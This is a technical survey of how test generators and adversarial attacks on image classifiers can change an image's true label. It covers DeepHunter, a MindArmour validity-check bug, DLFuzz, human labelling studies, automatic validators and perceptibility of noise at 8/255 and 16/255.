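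A changed picture may also lose its class without gaining a new one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) studies large changes that make a picture unrecognizable to people while the model still gives the original label. Borji's program repeatedly adjusts the picture to make the model more confident in that label. If the picture comes within a chosen L2 distance of the original, the program moves it back out to that distance. This reverses the usual attack, which limits the size of the change and tries to alter the prediction.

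Borji had proposed such attacks in 2022, but nobody had checked whether people mislabel the altered images. He asked five people to label CIFAR-10 photographs altered in this way, and others with Gaussian noise of the same L2 length. The second column below gives the smallest L-infinity radius that allows a change of that length, which is the length divided by √3072.

| L2 distance | Smallest possible L-infinity radius | People correct, Borji's attack | "Cannot tell", Borji's attack | People correct, Gaussian noise |
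|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unaltered) | 0 | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| 5 | 23 grey levels | 63% | 11% | 50% |
| 8 | 37 grey levels | 37% | 37% | 44% |
| 16 | 74 grey levels | 8% | 83% | 5% |

The model was right every time, with confidence near 100%. Five people are too few for precise figures, and the 8% comes from only 12 judgements (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%), but the fall from 85% is far too large to be due to chance. The study also can't show whether the attack is easier or harder to read than random noise.

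Most people answered "cannot tell" at the largest distance, so most of these pictures belong in the garbage class and are not invariance adversarial examples. They still matter to a tester, because a test that copies the seed's label would record a pass on a picture that most people cannot read. These distances are much larger than the usual 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10.

Handwritten digits survived the attack better. On MNIST, a second network not used in the attack still recognised 94% of the digits at an L2 distance of about 11, which is roughly the largest change that fits within an L-infinity radius of 0.4. Borji used that network as a stand-in for people, so the figure is only indirect evidence that people could read the digits. If they could, the direction of the change matters again, because most digits altered by hand within 0.4 changed class.

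An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 45% accuracy under PGD kept the original label on every picture Borji attacked, just as an ordinary network did. Checks based on the model's confidence flagged none of these pictures. A check that compared the network's internal activations with those for normal photographs flagged all of them, until Borji changed the attack to keep the activations normal.

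## DeepHunter's two-part rule, and what people said of generated test inputs

A limit on the L-infinity norm rejects an image of a digit with one white speck added, even if the digit is still easy to read, because a single pixel has changed too much. DeepHunter, a coverage-guided fuzzer that Xiaofei Xie and colleagues presented in 2019, avoids this by also counting the changed pixels. It accepts a mutated image if a few pixels have changed by any amount, or if many have changed by a little.

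### A few pixels by any amount, or many by a little

For a seed s and a mutant s′ with pixel values from 0 to 255, the rule in *DeepHunter* is

L∞(s, s′) ≤ 255, if L0(s, s′) < α · size(s),

L∞(s, s′) ≤ β · 255, otherwise.

Here size(s) is the number of pixels, and α and β are fractions between 0 and 1. The first line doesn't restrict anything, since no pixel can change by more than 255. So a mutant passes if it changes fewer than α · size(s) pixels or if it lies in the L-infinity ball of radius 255β. TensorFuzz's single limit would accept only mutants in the ball.

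MindArmour, a security library from Huawei that cites DeepHunter as its model, sets α to 0.02 and β to 0.2. For a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit, α · size(s) is 15.68 and 255β is 51. Up to 15 pixels may therefore change by any amount, but if 16 or more change, none may change by more than 51 grey levels.

A mutant with 12 background pixels changed from black to white passes because 12 is less than 15.68, even though its L-infinity distance from the seed is 255, the largest possible. A mutant with 400 background pixels each brightened by 60 grey levels falls under the second line, and fails because 60 is more than 51.

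Fifteen scattered white pixels are harmless, but 14 arranged as a bar across the top of a 1, two pixels thick and seven long, turn it into a passable 7. Random noise will almost never produce that bar, since there are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose 14 pixels out of 784. The first line of the rule is therefore safe only with mutators that don't search for harmful changes.

The number of pixels that can change by any amount also grows with the size of the image. In a photograph of 225 by 225 pixels, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, enough to replace all the content of a 31-by-31 square, which is nearly the size of a whole CIFAR-10 image.

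### One rotation or shift per mutant

DeepHunter has eight kinds of mutation. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine transformations (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). Xie, Chen and colleagues, in *Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, allow at most one affine transformation in a mutant's line of descent, but pixel changes may repeat. In their experience, repeated affine transformations tend to produce invalid images. A 6 rotated by 20 degrees is still a 6, but nine such rotations turn it into a 9.

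The two norms are unsuitable for judging rotations and shifts. Shifting a digit by one pixel makes a large change in the L-infinity norm and alters dozens of pixels, so the shifted digit fails both parts of the rule. DeepHunter therefore compares pixels with a reference image that already includes the affine transformation, so the rule limits only later pixel changes. It is a separate assumption that the rotation or shift itself keeps the class.

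Xie and colleagues write the assumption as O(x′) = O(x) for every mutant x′ of x, where O is again the human labeller. DeepHunter reports an error when the network classifies the seed correctly but gives the mutant a different label. In one experiment they took 500 correctly classified MNIST test images as seeds and ran the fuzzer for 2,000 iterations on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. It reported 2,096 errors when guided by neuron coverage, 390 when unguided, and 680 when it chose seeds as TensorFuzz does, favouring recent inputs. These counts include any false alarms from mutants that had become another digit.

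### What a validity of 98% covers

*DeepHunter* reports that its mutations produce tests with the same meaning as the seed "by up to a 98% validity ratio". An abstract of the paper on the conference website gives 98% without "up to". With those words, 98% is the best result rather than the average.

Even if the 98% figure is correct, a tester could see many false alarms, because the tester looks only at the failures. Suppose a fuzzer makes 1,000 mutants, of which 980 keep the seed's class. If the network misclassifies 3% of those 980, there are 29 real failures. The other 20 mutants no longer show the seed's digit, so the network will probably give most of them a different label. If it does so for 18, the fuzzer reports 47 failures, and 38% of them are false alarms. This share is larger for a more accurate network, because it produces fewer real failures.

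### MindArmour's reversed check

Huawei's MindArmour, a library built on the company's neural-network framework MindSpore, implements the rule in *mindarmour.fuzz_testing.fuzzing*. A comment in the function `_is_trans_valid` correctly describes DeepHunter's rule, which accepts a mutant if few pixels have changed and otherwise requires the largest change to be below 0.2 × 255. But the code swaps the two branches. If more than 2% of the values have changed, it requires only that the largest change be below 256, which is always true, and if 2% or fewer have changed, it requires the largest change to be below 51.

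The table compares the rule and the code on four mutants of a 28-by-28 digit:

| Mutant | Pixels changed | Largest change | DeepHunter's rule | MindArmour's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few white specks | 12 | 255 | pass | fail |
| Faint noise | 700 | 40 | pass | pass |
| Brightened background | 400 | 60 | fail | pass |
| Television static | 780 | 255 | fail | pass |

The code rejects only mutants that change 15 pixels or fewer and change at least one of them by 51 or more. Noise, blur, contrast and rotation nearly always change far more pixels than that, so the check rejects almost nothing except the specks that DeepHunter was meant to allow.

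Swapping the branches wouldn't be enough to repair the function, because it compares each mutant with its direct parent instead of a reference image. The corrected check would reject nearly every shift and rotation, and it would let pixel changes add up over the generations.

The thresholds of 51 and 256 also assume pixels from 0 to 255, but the example in MindSpore's documentation uses random images with values between 0 and 1. If the mutants stay on that scale, no difference exceeds 1, and every mutant passes whichever way round the branches are.

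The restriction on affine transformations works. After a rotation, a shift or a gradient attack, a flag limits all further mutations to pixel changes. But the example settings include a 90-degree rotation, and a single rotation of that size turns a 1 into a dash.

MindArmour then gives every mutant its seed's label and reports the share of matching predictions as the model's accuracy. Because this check is so weak, a low score may mean that the model is fragile or that people could not recognize the images.

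### DLFuzz and very small changes

Another way to protect the label is to keep the change too small to see. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, built a fuzzer that doesn't draw its noise at random. It follows the gradient of

Σcᵢ − c + λΣnⱼ.

c is the network's score for its original answer, and the cᵢ are its scores for the next-best classes, four by default. Raising the first part of the formula pushes the picture towards another class, as an attack does. The nⱼ are the outputs of neurons that DLFuzz targets to increase coverage, and λ sets the weight of this second goal.

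DLFuzz doesn't need labelled seeds, because if the original and altered pictures show the same thing and the network labels them differently, at least one label is wrong. To make it likely that both pictures show the same thing, Guo and colleagues aim for an L2 distance of less than 0.02 between them. Their algorithm uses this threshold to choose which mutants to keep mutating, but doesn't apply it to the failures it reports. The distances they give for the three ImageNet networks are all below 0.02, but the distance for one MNIST network is 0.28.

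The people who built DLFuzz also judged its output. They looked through all 366 failing inputs and found none that had changed its identity. The inputs weren't independent, because DLFuzz made them from only 20 seed images per network, often several from the same seed. If they had been independent, this result would put the true share of changed inputs below 1% at 95% confidence.

### Asking 220 other people

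Riccio and Tonella had outsiders judge the output of DLFuzz and four other generators. DLFuzz and DeepXplore change pixels directly. DeepXplore brightens or darkens the whole picture, or puts patches on it. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations (the generator by Dunn and colleagues) alter numbers inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce pictures like those in its training set. DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing, moves the points that define its curves, and converts the result back into pixels.

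Each generator supplied 100 images based on MNIST, 100 based on the house numbers in SVHN and 20 based on ImageNet, except that DeepJanus has no version for ImageNet. The network under test had misclassified every image, so the study measures the quality of reported failures. To save computing time, the study used only 5s as digit seeds and only pizzas as ImageNet seeds.

Two people judged each picture. For digits, they chose one of the ten classes or "not a handwritten digit" (for house numbers, "not a house number"). The 220 assessors came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and each had to answer a trivial question correctly to show they were paying attention. Riccio and Tonella excluded 166 of the 1,080 pictures because the two assessors disagreed about validity. Of those 166, 134 were house numbers. The results therefore describe the clearer cases.

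By "valid", they mean that people can confidently assign the picture to some class in the dataset. They then asked separately how many of the valid pictures still belonged to the seed's class. In the table, "valid" is the first share and "kept" is the second, both in per cent:

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept |
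|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | pixels | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | pixels | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | generative model | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | generative model | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | line drawing | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

DeepHunter's 98% is the share of mutants that keep the seed's meaning, so the comparable figure here is roughly the product of the two shares, which is 99% for DLFuzz on MNIST and 8% for Sinvad on SVHN.

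### Still a digit, but a different one

Sinvad's house numbers show why the share of recognisable images and the share that kept their class need separate columns. People recognised 90% of the images as digits, but only 9% of those were still 5s. One had become a clear 1, so the reported failure may be a false alarm. On MNIST, almost all the images from the two generators based on generative models were readable digits, but over 40% of the readable ones had changed class. Dunn and colleagues had found that around 80% of their tests kept the label, whereas the assessors here found 54% for the same generator on MNIST and 46% on SVHN.

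Changing pixels directly worked better on MNIST. The 99% for DLFuzz agrees with what its inventors saw, this time with judges who had no stake in the tool. DeepXplore's main weakness was its brightness control, which turned some digits almost completely white or black. A limit on each pixel's total change would have prevented that. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the distance from the original seed, for example the Euclidean distance, because DeepXplore and DLFuzz have either no limit or one that applies only to single steps, which can add up. TensorFuzz already limits the distance from the seed, in the L-infinity norm, but they didn't test it, so their results for pixel changes come from generators without such a limit.

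The 50% for DLFuzz on SVHN is harder to explain, because its changes are slight and seem unlikely to have turned half of the 5s into other digits. House-number pictures are small and often blurred, and some include part of a neighbouring digit, so people may have misread the originals too. The surveys contained only generated pictures and the attention question, so the study doesn't measure how often people would have read the unaltered seeds as 5s. The seeds that were easiest to push into an error may also have been the ones that looked least like a 5. In either case the tester has the same problem, since the expected answer is one that people don't give.

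The ImageNet figures rest on very few pictures. A result of 20 out of 20 has a 95% confidence interval that reaches down to 83%. The assessors agreed on only ten of Sinvad's photographs, and six of those were valid, so "83% kept" means five out of six. The form was also easier than the one for digits, because its options (pizza, the network's own answer, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects") gave the assessors a strong hint of what they might be looking at.

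### Letting a program judge validity

Hiring 220 people for every test run is impractical, so researchers have tried to automate the judgement. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds pictures like its training data well and unfamiliar ones badly. Their validator, which Riccio and Tonella call DAIV, estimates how probable the input is given the reconstruction, and rejects the input if that probability is below a threshold. They set the threshold at the value that best separates the real dataset from a second, unrelated one.

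By this test, an average of 42% of the inputs from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third generator, DeepConcolic, were invalid, and in the worst case all of them were. Dola and colleagues also found that invalid inputs can inflate coverage. In one sample, DeepXplore's valid inputs activated 36 of the 52 neurons in a small digit classifier, and adding invalid ones raised the count to 42. To avoid this, they have the generator search for inputs that meet the testing goal and are also probable according to the autoencoder.

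Riccio and Tonella compared DAIV with their assessors, along with SelfOracle, a similar validator that needs no second dataset. It sets its threshold from the reconstruction errors on the training data, and they configured it to reject only 0.01% of normal pictures. They report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time on average and call this a good match. Adding up the counts in their results gives a less favourable picture:

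| | People: valid (819 pictures) | People: invalid (95 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepts | 603 | 55 |
| DAIV rejects | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle accepts | 712 | 66 |
| SelfOracle rejects | 107 | 29 |

DAIV agreed with people on 70% of these 914 pictures and SelfOracle on 81%. A program that accepted everything would have agreed on 90%. People could recognise most of the pictures that the validators rejected.

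The validators' correct rejections were mostly luck as well. All 29 of SelfOracle's, and 30 of DAIV's 40, were house numbers generated by DeepJanus. These are black-and-white drawings that look nothing like the colour photographs in SVHN, and the validators rejected nearly all of them, readable or not. DAIV's other correct rejections were house numbers generated by DeepXplore. It rejected 10 of the 16 invalid ones, but also 31 of the 52 valid ones, which is almost the same proportion. Neither validator correctly rejected any pictures on MNIST or ImageNet.

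On MNIST, an autoencoder trained on clean digits tends to rebuild a noisy one with a black background, so the noise counts as reconstruction error. If 640 background pixels each have a brightness of 0.1, the squared error is 6.4, about as much as from six completely wrong pixels. People can still read digits with such noise. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that the assessors had recognised, which suggests that the 42% reported by Dola and colleagues is well above the share that people would have found unreadable. Random noise within an L-infinity ball speckles the background in the same way, so these validators are poorly suited to the tests that TensorFuzz makes.

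On ImageNet they make the opposite error. Their autoencoders learned so many textures and edges from the photographs that they could reconstruct almost any image, including pictures from Sinvad that people saw as incoherent patches.

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) objects more generally that generative models encode features such as shape and easily filter out changes to single pixels. For pixel changes, it returns instead to a ball around the seed, whose size it bases on the separation between classes, the distance that Yang and colleagues measured.

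Even a validator that always agreed with people about validity would not detect that an input's label had changed, because a clear 1 made from a 5 still resembles the training data. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's house numbers, including those that were no longer 5s. Riccio and Tonella therefore want generators to include a separate mechanism for preserving the label.

Until one exists, a tester can show people a random sample of the reported failures. If all 100 failures in a sample still show the seed's class, false alarms of this kind make up less than about 3% of all reported failures, at 95% confidence.

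## Colour photographs: what people see at 8/255 and 16/255

For colour photographs, most researchers use a radius of 8/255, or 8 grey levels. The customary radius for handwritten digits is almost ten times as large, and even at that radius only about a quarter of the digits that a researcher altered by hand changed class. Photographs have to be tested separately, by having people look at them, because a small change could matter more in a photograph. A digit is nearly black and white, whereas in a photograph a faint difference between two greys can be the edge of an animal's ear.

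### Noticing a change and naming a class

Experimenters have put two different questions to people: whether a picture looks altered, and what it shows. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, write both as formal conditions. Let P(y | x) be the share of people who give picture x the label y. The class survives a change from x to x′ if the most common label stays the same:

arg max P(y | x) = arg max P(y | x′).

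Fazlija and colleagues count a change as imperceptible if it raises or lowers people's average rating of how modified the pictures look by no more than 0.2. They study changes with no limit on the pixels, such as recolouring a wall. None of the six such attacks they tested with 346 participants met this condition.

The first condition depends only on the most common label. If 95 people in 100 call a photograph "cat" before the change and only 40 do afterwards, with the other 60 spread over many classes, the condition still holds. A tester who copies the label "cat" to the changed photograph would want to know that fewer people now agree with it.

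Whether a picture looks altered and whether it keeps its class are separate questions. A photograph of a truck covered in coloured speckle looks altered but still shows a truck. If noise has turned a blurry cat into a blurry dog, viewers who haven't seen the original will say "dog" and see no reason to suspect the picture. Failing to notice a change implies that the class has survived only if viewers compare the two versions side by side.

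### How often people spot the noise

In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) add noise to photographs of faces so that image generators trained on them cannot imitate the person. To test whether people see the noise, they showed 26 volunteers each altered photograph beside its original and asked which was altered. Volunteers could also answer that the two were the same. At each radius, every volunteer judged 30 pairs, three for each of ten people, giving 780 judgements in total.

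In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people 25 altered and 25 unaltered photographs, one at a time in random order. Participants labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". The noise in the altered photographs is meant to make a model that answers questions about pictures describe a different picture. The results are averages over ten groups of people.

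| Radius | Side by side: picked the altered photograph | One at a time: flagged an altered photograph | One at a time: flagged an unaltered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | – | – |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 42% | 2% |

At 16/255, people spotted the noise more than twice as often in the first study as in the second. Most of that gap could come from the design of the two tasks.

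In the side-by-side task, viewers can compare the altered photograph with the original, but someone who sees only one photograph has to decide whether a grainy patch comes from added noise, a cheap camera or file compression. The participants were also cautious. At 16/255 they flagged only 2% of the unaltered photographs, so they must have left many doubtful cases unflagged.

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. It assumes that viewers' impressions of a photograph's noisiness follow a bell curve, and that added noise shifts the curve upwards without changing its width. A viewer judging one photograph at a time flags it when the impression passes a personal threshold. Since viewers flagged 2% of unaltered photographs and 42% of altered ones, the threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the average impression for unaltered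 photographs and 0.20 above the average for altered ones. The estimated shift is the difference, 1.85 standard deviations.

With two photographs side by side, the viewer needs no threshold and just picks the noisier one. At 16/255, the model predicts that viewers choose correctly with probability Φ(1.85/√2), or about 90%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Xu and colleagues measured 88.3%. At 8/255 the model predicts 73% and they measured 60.8%, but some volunteers will have answered "the same" instead of guessing. The close match at 16/255 may be partly luck, because the photographs, the attacks and the people all differed. Still, viewers can evidently score 42% in one task and nearly 90% in the other when the noise is equally visible.

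Every pair contained an altered photograph, so "the same" was never correct. A volunteer who saw no difference would score 0% by saying so and 50% by guessing between the two photographs. Xu and colleagues instead interpret the 35% at 4/255 as pure chance, since the volunteers had three possible answers. If volunteers saw the difference in a share d of the judgements, they would score d by answering "the same" in the rest, or d + (1 − d)/2 by guessing in the rest. Under these assumptions, they saw the difference in between 77% and 88% of the judgements at 16/255, between 22% and 61% at 8/255, and at most 35% at 4/255.

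In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 photographs each, ten from each of four attacks, all altered at 16/255. They told the participants that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. The average over the four attacks therefore had to be 50%, however visible the noise was, so the percentages only rank the attacks. Participants picked 84% of the photographs from an attack called AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA, 32% from M-Attack-V2 and 30% from M-Attack. Noise within the same per-pixel limit can thus differ greatly in how visible it is.

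Such results also depend on what participants know in advance. Fazlija and colleagues list priming among the common faults of online studies, along with inattentive participants and people who misstate their qualifications. Their procedure tests for colour blindness and checks that participants have understood the task. Zhao and colleagues' participants knew they were looking for noise, so someone who only glanced at the photographs would probably notice it less often.

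Participants in these experiments were not asked what the photographs showed. A tester can learn from the results that noise at 16/255 is usually visible beside the original, but not whether the picture has kept its class.

### Measuring the distance between two pictures

Hiring people takes time, so many researchers compute an image distance instead. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two pictures window by window on average brightness, contrast, and how closely the pixel values rise and fall together. It gives 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both pictures through a trained neural network and measures how far the internal activations differ, so identical pictures score 0. Its designers tuned it to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original.

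Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, present 216,000 altered images for testing programs that detect AI-generated pictures. They made the noise by attacking seven such detectors at once, on crops of 256 by 256 pixels. The average distances from the originals were:

| Radius | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| 16/255 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 32/255 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Like Shirian and colleagues, Eddoubi and colleagues don't take a low distance as evidence that people can't see a change. They decline to call any of these changes imperceptible, and they describe those at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable. (In their dataset the label is "AI-generated" or "real". It depends on where a picture came from, so no amount of noise can change it.)

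Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, use noise that changes a model's confidence in its answer about a photograph without changing the answer. They report similar figures at 8/255, with an average LPIPS of 0.067 and an average SSIM of 0.892. For comparison, resaving photographs as high-quality JPEG files gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping others by two pixels and stretching them back to size gave 0.074. They call the noise small but don't claim it is invisible, because a close look reveals it in a minority of the pictures.

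The cropped photographs also show why an image distance cannot determine whether a photograph keeps its class. Trimming two pixels from a photograph of a dog moves it slightly further in LPIPS than the attack does, but everyone would still call it a dog. Both measures give only the distance from the original, not which class the change moves towards. They are also imperfect measures of visibility, as Fazlija and colleagues cite findings that the standard ones predict human perception poorly.

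Averages also hide large differences between pictures. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' data, the most distorted photograph had an LPIPS of 0.385, almost six times the average, under the same limit of 8/255. Part of the reason is texture, and the formula for SSIM shows how. If the added noise has an average of zero, has variance s² and is independent of the picture, the brightness part of the formula stays at 1. The rest becomes

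(2σ² + C) / (2σ² + s² + C),

where σ² is the variance of the original pixels in the window and C is a constant, about 58.5 for grey levels. Suppose the noise adds or subtracts exactly ε at each pixel, so that s² = ε². A smooth wall might have a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, and grass one of 40:

| Window | SSIM at ε = 8 | SSIM at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth wall (σ = 2) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
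| Grass (σ = 40) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The same noise is easier to see on a wall, where it hides the faint variation in the surface, than in grass. Photographs of faces contain large areas of smooth skin, which may have helped Xu and colleagues' volunteers notice the noise.

### Noise that pushes people towards a class

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed noise with a radius of 32 grey levels that fooled ten networks at once. They had first given each network an extra layer that imitates the uneven resolution of the human eye. Participants saw each photograph for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two classes such as "cat" and "dog".

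People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals, and more than on photographs with the same noise added upside down. Flipping the noise doesn't change its amount, so the second difference came from how the noise lined up with the picture. In another part of the experiment, the photograph belonged to neither of the two classes on offer, and people chose a class more often when the noise was aimed at it.

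A glimpse that short leaves no time for a second look, so these mistakes don't establish that the photographs' true labels had changed.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, dropped the very short exposure and used much weaker noise. They made two altered copies of a photograph of, for example, a vase, one aimed at "cat" and the other at "truck", and asked participants which looked more like a cat. Neither copy looked like a cat, and someone unaffected by the noise would pick each one half the time. Participants chose the copy aimed at "cat" reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 grey levels.

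Nobody in this experiment would have labelled the vase "cat", so the image kept its class. But the result is evidence against the idea that noise aimed at a model is meaningless to people. If a change of 2 grey levels shifts people's forced choices in the intended direction, a change of 16 or 32 in the same direction might alter the label, at least in a picture that was already hard to recognise.

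### CIFAR-10 photographs at 8/255

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify photographs attacked at a radius of 8/255. They also trained a CIFAR-10 network that reached a robust accuracy of about 74% at that radius. Based on how accuracy grew with network size and the amount of data, they predicted that it would level off near 90%, no matter how much computing power anyone used.

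To find out why, they ran a small study in which people labelled the attacked images that had fooled the network. They estimated that people would also reach only about 90% accuracy on the attacked test set. They attribute the shortfall to the attack, which left some pictures that no longer fitted their original labels.

This affects the tester's rule. The network failed on 26% of the images. If people would be right about all the images that the network classified correctly, the 10% that people get "wrong" must be among those failures. The expected answer would then be one that people don't give in about 38% of the recorded failures (10/26).

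That share is rough, because the study was small and both percentages are rounded. Some of the 10% may also be photographs that people misread even before they were altered. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the five people in Borji's experiment named the official class of only 85% of the unaltered ones. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool a network, not people, so a search aimed at people might find a change of class in balls where this one did not.

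CIFAR-10 balls from different classes don't overlap below a radius of 27 grey levels, but people rejected some of the copied labels at less than a third of that radius. These rejections couldn't be predicted from the geometry of the dataset.

### Failures from 16/255 to 32/255

In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) altered photographs with the formula-generated patterns that computer artists use to imitate natural textures. At 16/255, one of their altered cats resembles a shower curtain. "Tabby cat" and "shower curtain" are both ImageNet classes, and a curtain with a cat printed on it would belong to the second. We can't tell from one picture how often this happens, but it shows that a change of 16 grey levels can make a photograph resemble another class if the change forms a regular pattern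 across the whole image.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked people to label altered pictures. Changes within 25/255 misled some of the labellers. The researchers conclude that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two pictures to look alike to people.

At 32/255, photographs can move from one CIFAR-10 class to another. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran a gradient search against networks they had trained to resist attacks, and it produced pictures with recognisable features of the new class. The same kind of search against an ordinary network produced changes that looked like meaningless noise. Their evidence is printed examples, not a count of people's labels, but 32 grey levels is also above the radius of 27 at which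 balls from different classes begin to overlap.

### The network behind the noise

A gradient search can change an ordinary network's answer by altering only faint patterns that people ignore, because the network responds to many of them. A network trained to resist attacks ignores most of these patterns, so within the same limit the search has to alter features that the network still uses, and people tend to use these too. The better the network resists attacks, the more likely it is that a reported failure shows a real change of class. This may be why Bartoldson and colleagues, who attacked the strongest network of its time, found images that no longer fit their labels at a radius as small as 8/255.

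Elsayed and colleagues got a similar effect by attacking ten networks together. Noise that fools all ten is more likely to involve something visible in the picture than noise that fools only one, which may depend on a quirk of that network.

### Small pictures and faint edges

A search within radius ε can change the difference between two neighbouring areas by up to 2ε, because it can darken one and brighten the other. It can therefore erase any edge with a contrast of up to 16 grey levels at 8/255, 32 at 16/255 and 64 at 32/255. If a pale bird is 14 grey levels brighter than the hazy sky behind it, darkening the bird by 7 and brightening the sky by 7 makes the bird vanish, and both changes are within the customary limit. Random noise practically never does this, because it averages out over the bird's pixels. A black dog on snow differs from its background by perhaps 170 grey levels, and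 at least 138 remain even at 16/255.

The size of the picture also matters. In a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, an animal's head may cover 4 by 4 pixels. In a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the same head covers 32 by 32. Independent noise at 8/255 shifts the average brightness of the small head by about 1.2 grey levels and that of the large one by about 0.14. The large photograph also shows whiskers, fur and the shape of the eyes, so noise found by a search would have to alter many details in matching ways before people saw a different animal. In the small photograph, changing a few of the head's 16 pixels can remove an ear.

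For the same reason, a result from one dataset can't be assumed to hold for another at the same ε. Bartoldson and colleagues' finding about CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is no evidence that the same share of large photographs changes class at that ε. Finding that large photographs keep their class also wouldn't show that small ones do.

### Why visible noise can leave the class intact

Most people have seen grain in a photograph taken in poor light and still recognised what the picture showed. Fine, irregular noise averages out along an object's outline, as it does over a pen stroke, and the viewer treats the grain as a flaw in the photograph. Noise at 16/255 can therefore be easy to spot, as it was for Xu and colleagues' volunteers, and still leave a face recognisable as a face.

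People may mistake a regular pattern in the noise for part of the scene. Stripes can look like fabric, and a patch of fur-like texture can look like an animal.

Strong enough random noise makes photographs unreadable, as Borji found on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise of L2 length 5 and more. Uniform random noise on these pictures has an L2 length of only about 1 at 8/255 and about 2 at 16/255. The noise at 8/255 is therefore a fifth of the smallest amount Borji tried, but someone would still have to show people such pictures to learn how many lose their class.

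## A 2026 fuzzer that gives every input dimension its own bounds

The testers in the previous sections chose one radius and applied it to every pixel. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*, Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui present a fuzzer that accepts separate lower and upper limits for each coordinate. In principle, it can also test networks whose inputs aren't pictures, such as tables with euros in one column and percentages in another. The fuzzer can read the limits and the expected answer from a file, so the test results depend heavily on how someone chose those limits.

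### Boxes and VNN-LIB files

Zhang and Sui use the term "specification" for the limits and the expected answer together. The limits form a box containing every input x with lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each coordinate i. The expected answer is a condition that the network's output must meet everywhere in the box, usually that a particular class gets the highest score. A violation is an input in the box whose output fails the condition.

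An L-infinity ball is a box whose limits all lie ε from the seed, but a general box may be wide in one dimension and narrow in another. *AutoSpec* (2024), which presents a program that generates specifications from data, also uses boxes, because they can express many practical requirements and current verifiers process them efficiently.

The usual file format for specifications is VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) includes a small example with ten inputs, each with inequalities for its lower and upper limits. The format allows the distance between these limits to differ from input to input. The rest of the file describes a failure, for instance that some other class scores at least as high as the expected one. If a verifier proves that no input meets all the conditions in the file, it has certified the box.

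A box can also include range clipping if its limits stay within the training range. Zhang and Sui's formulas don't ensure this. They build the box from xᵢ ± ε and later clamp each mutant only to those limits, so at a radius of 8 grey levels a black pixel could fall to −8, which an ordinary image file can't store. If a VNN-LIB file already contains the clipped limits, the fuzzer keeps mutants within them. A tester can check by looking up a black pixel's lower limit in the file.

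### One round of the loop

Like TensorFuzz, the fuzzer keeps a corpus of inputs and mutates them again and again. It starts with one seed for each specification and stores an unaltered copy of the seed, a class label and a number called the energy. In each round it draws a batch of inputs from the corpus, with probabilities proportional to their energies, and applies one kind of mutation to the whole batch:

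- With probability 50%, it follows the gradient, using projected gradient descent or a single step.
- With probability 30%, it adds Gaussian noise.
- With probability 20%, it adds or subtracts the same fraction of a step at every coordinate, with random signs, to push the input towards the edges of the box.

The fuzzer then clamps each coordinate to its own limits. As in TensorFuzz, these limits come from the original seed, not from the parent input. The network processes the whole batch in one pass. An extra layer before the network clamps the inputs, and another after it checks the outputs.

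The fuzzer adds a mutant to the corpus if the mutant activates a neuron that no earlier input had activated, or if it violates its specification. The fuzzer assigns an energy of 10 for new coverage and 100 for a violation, so it returns to a violating input ten times as often as to one that only added coverage.

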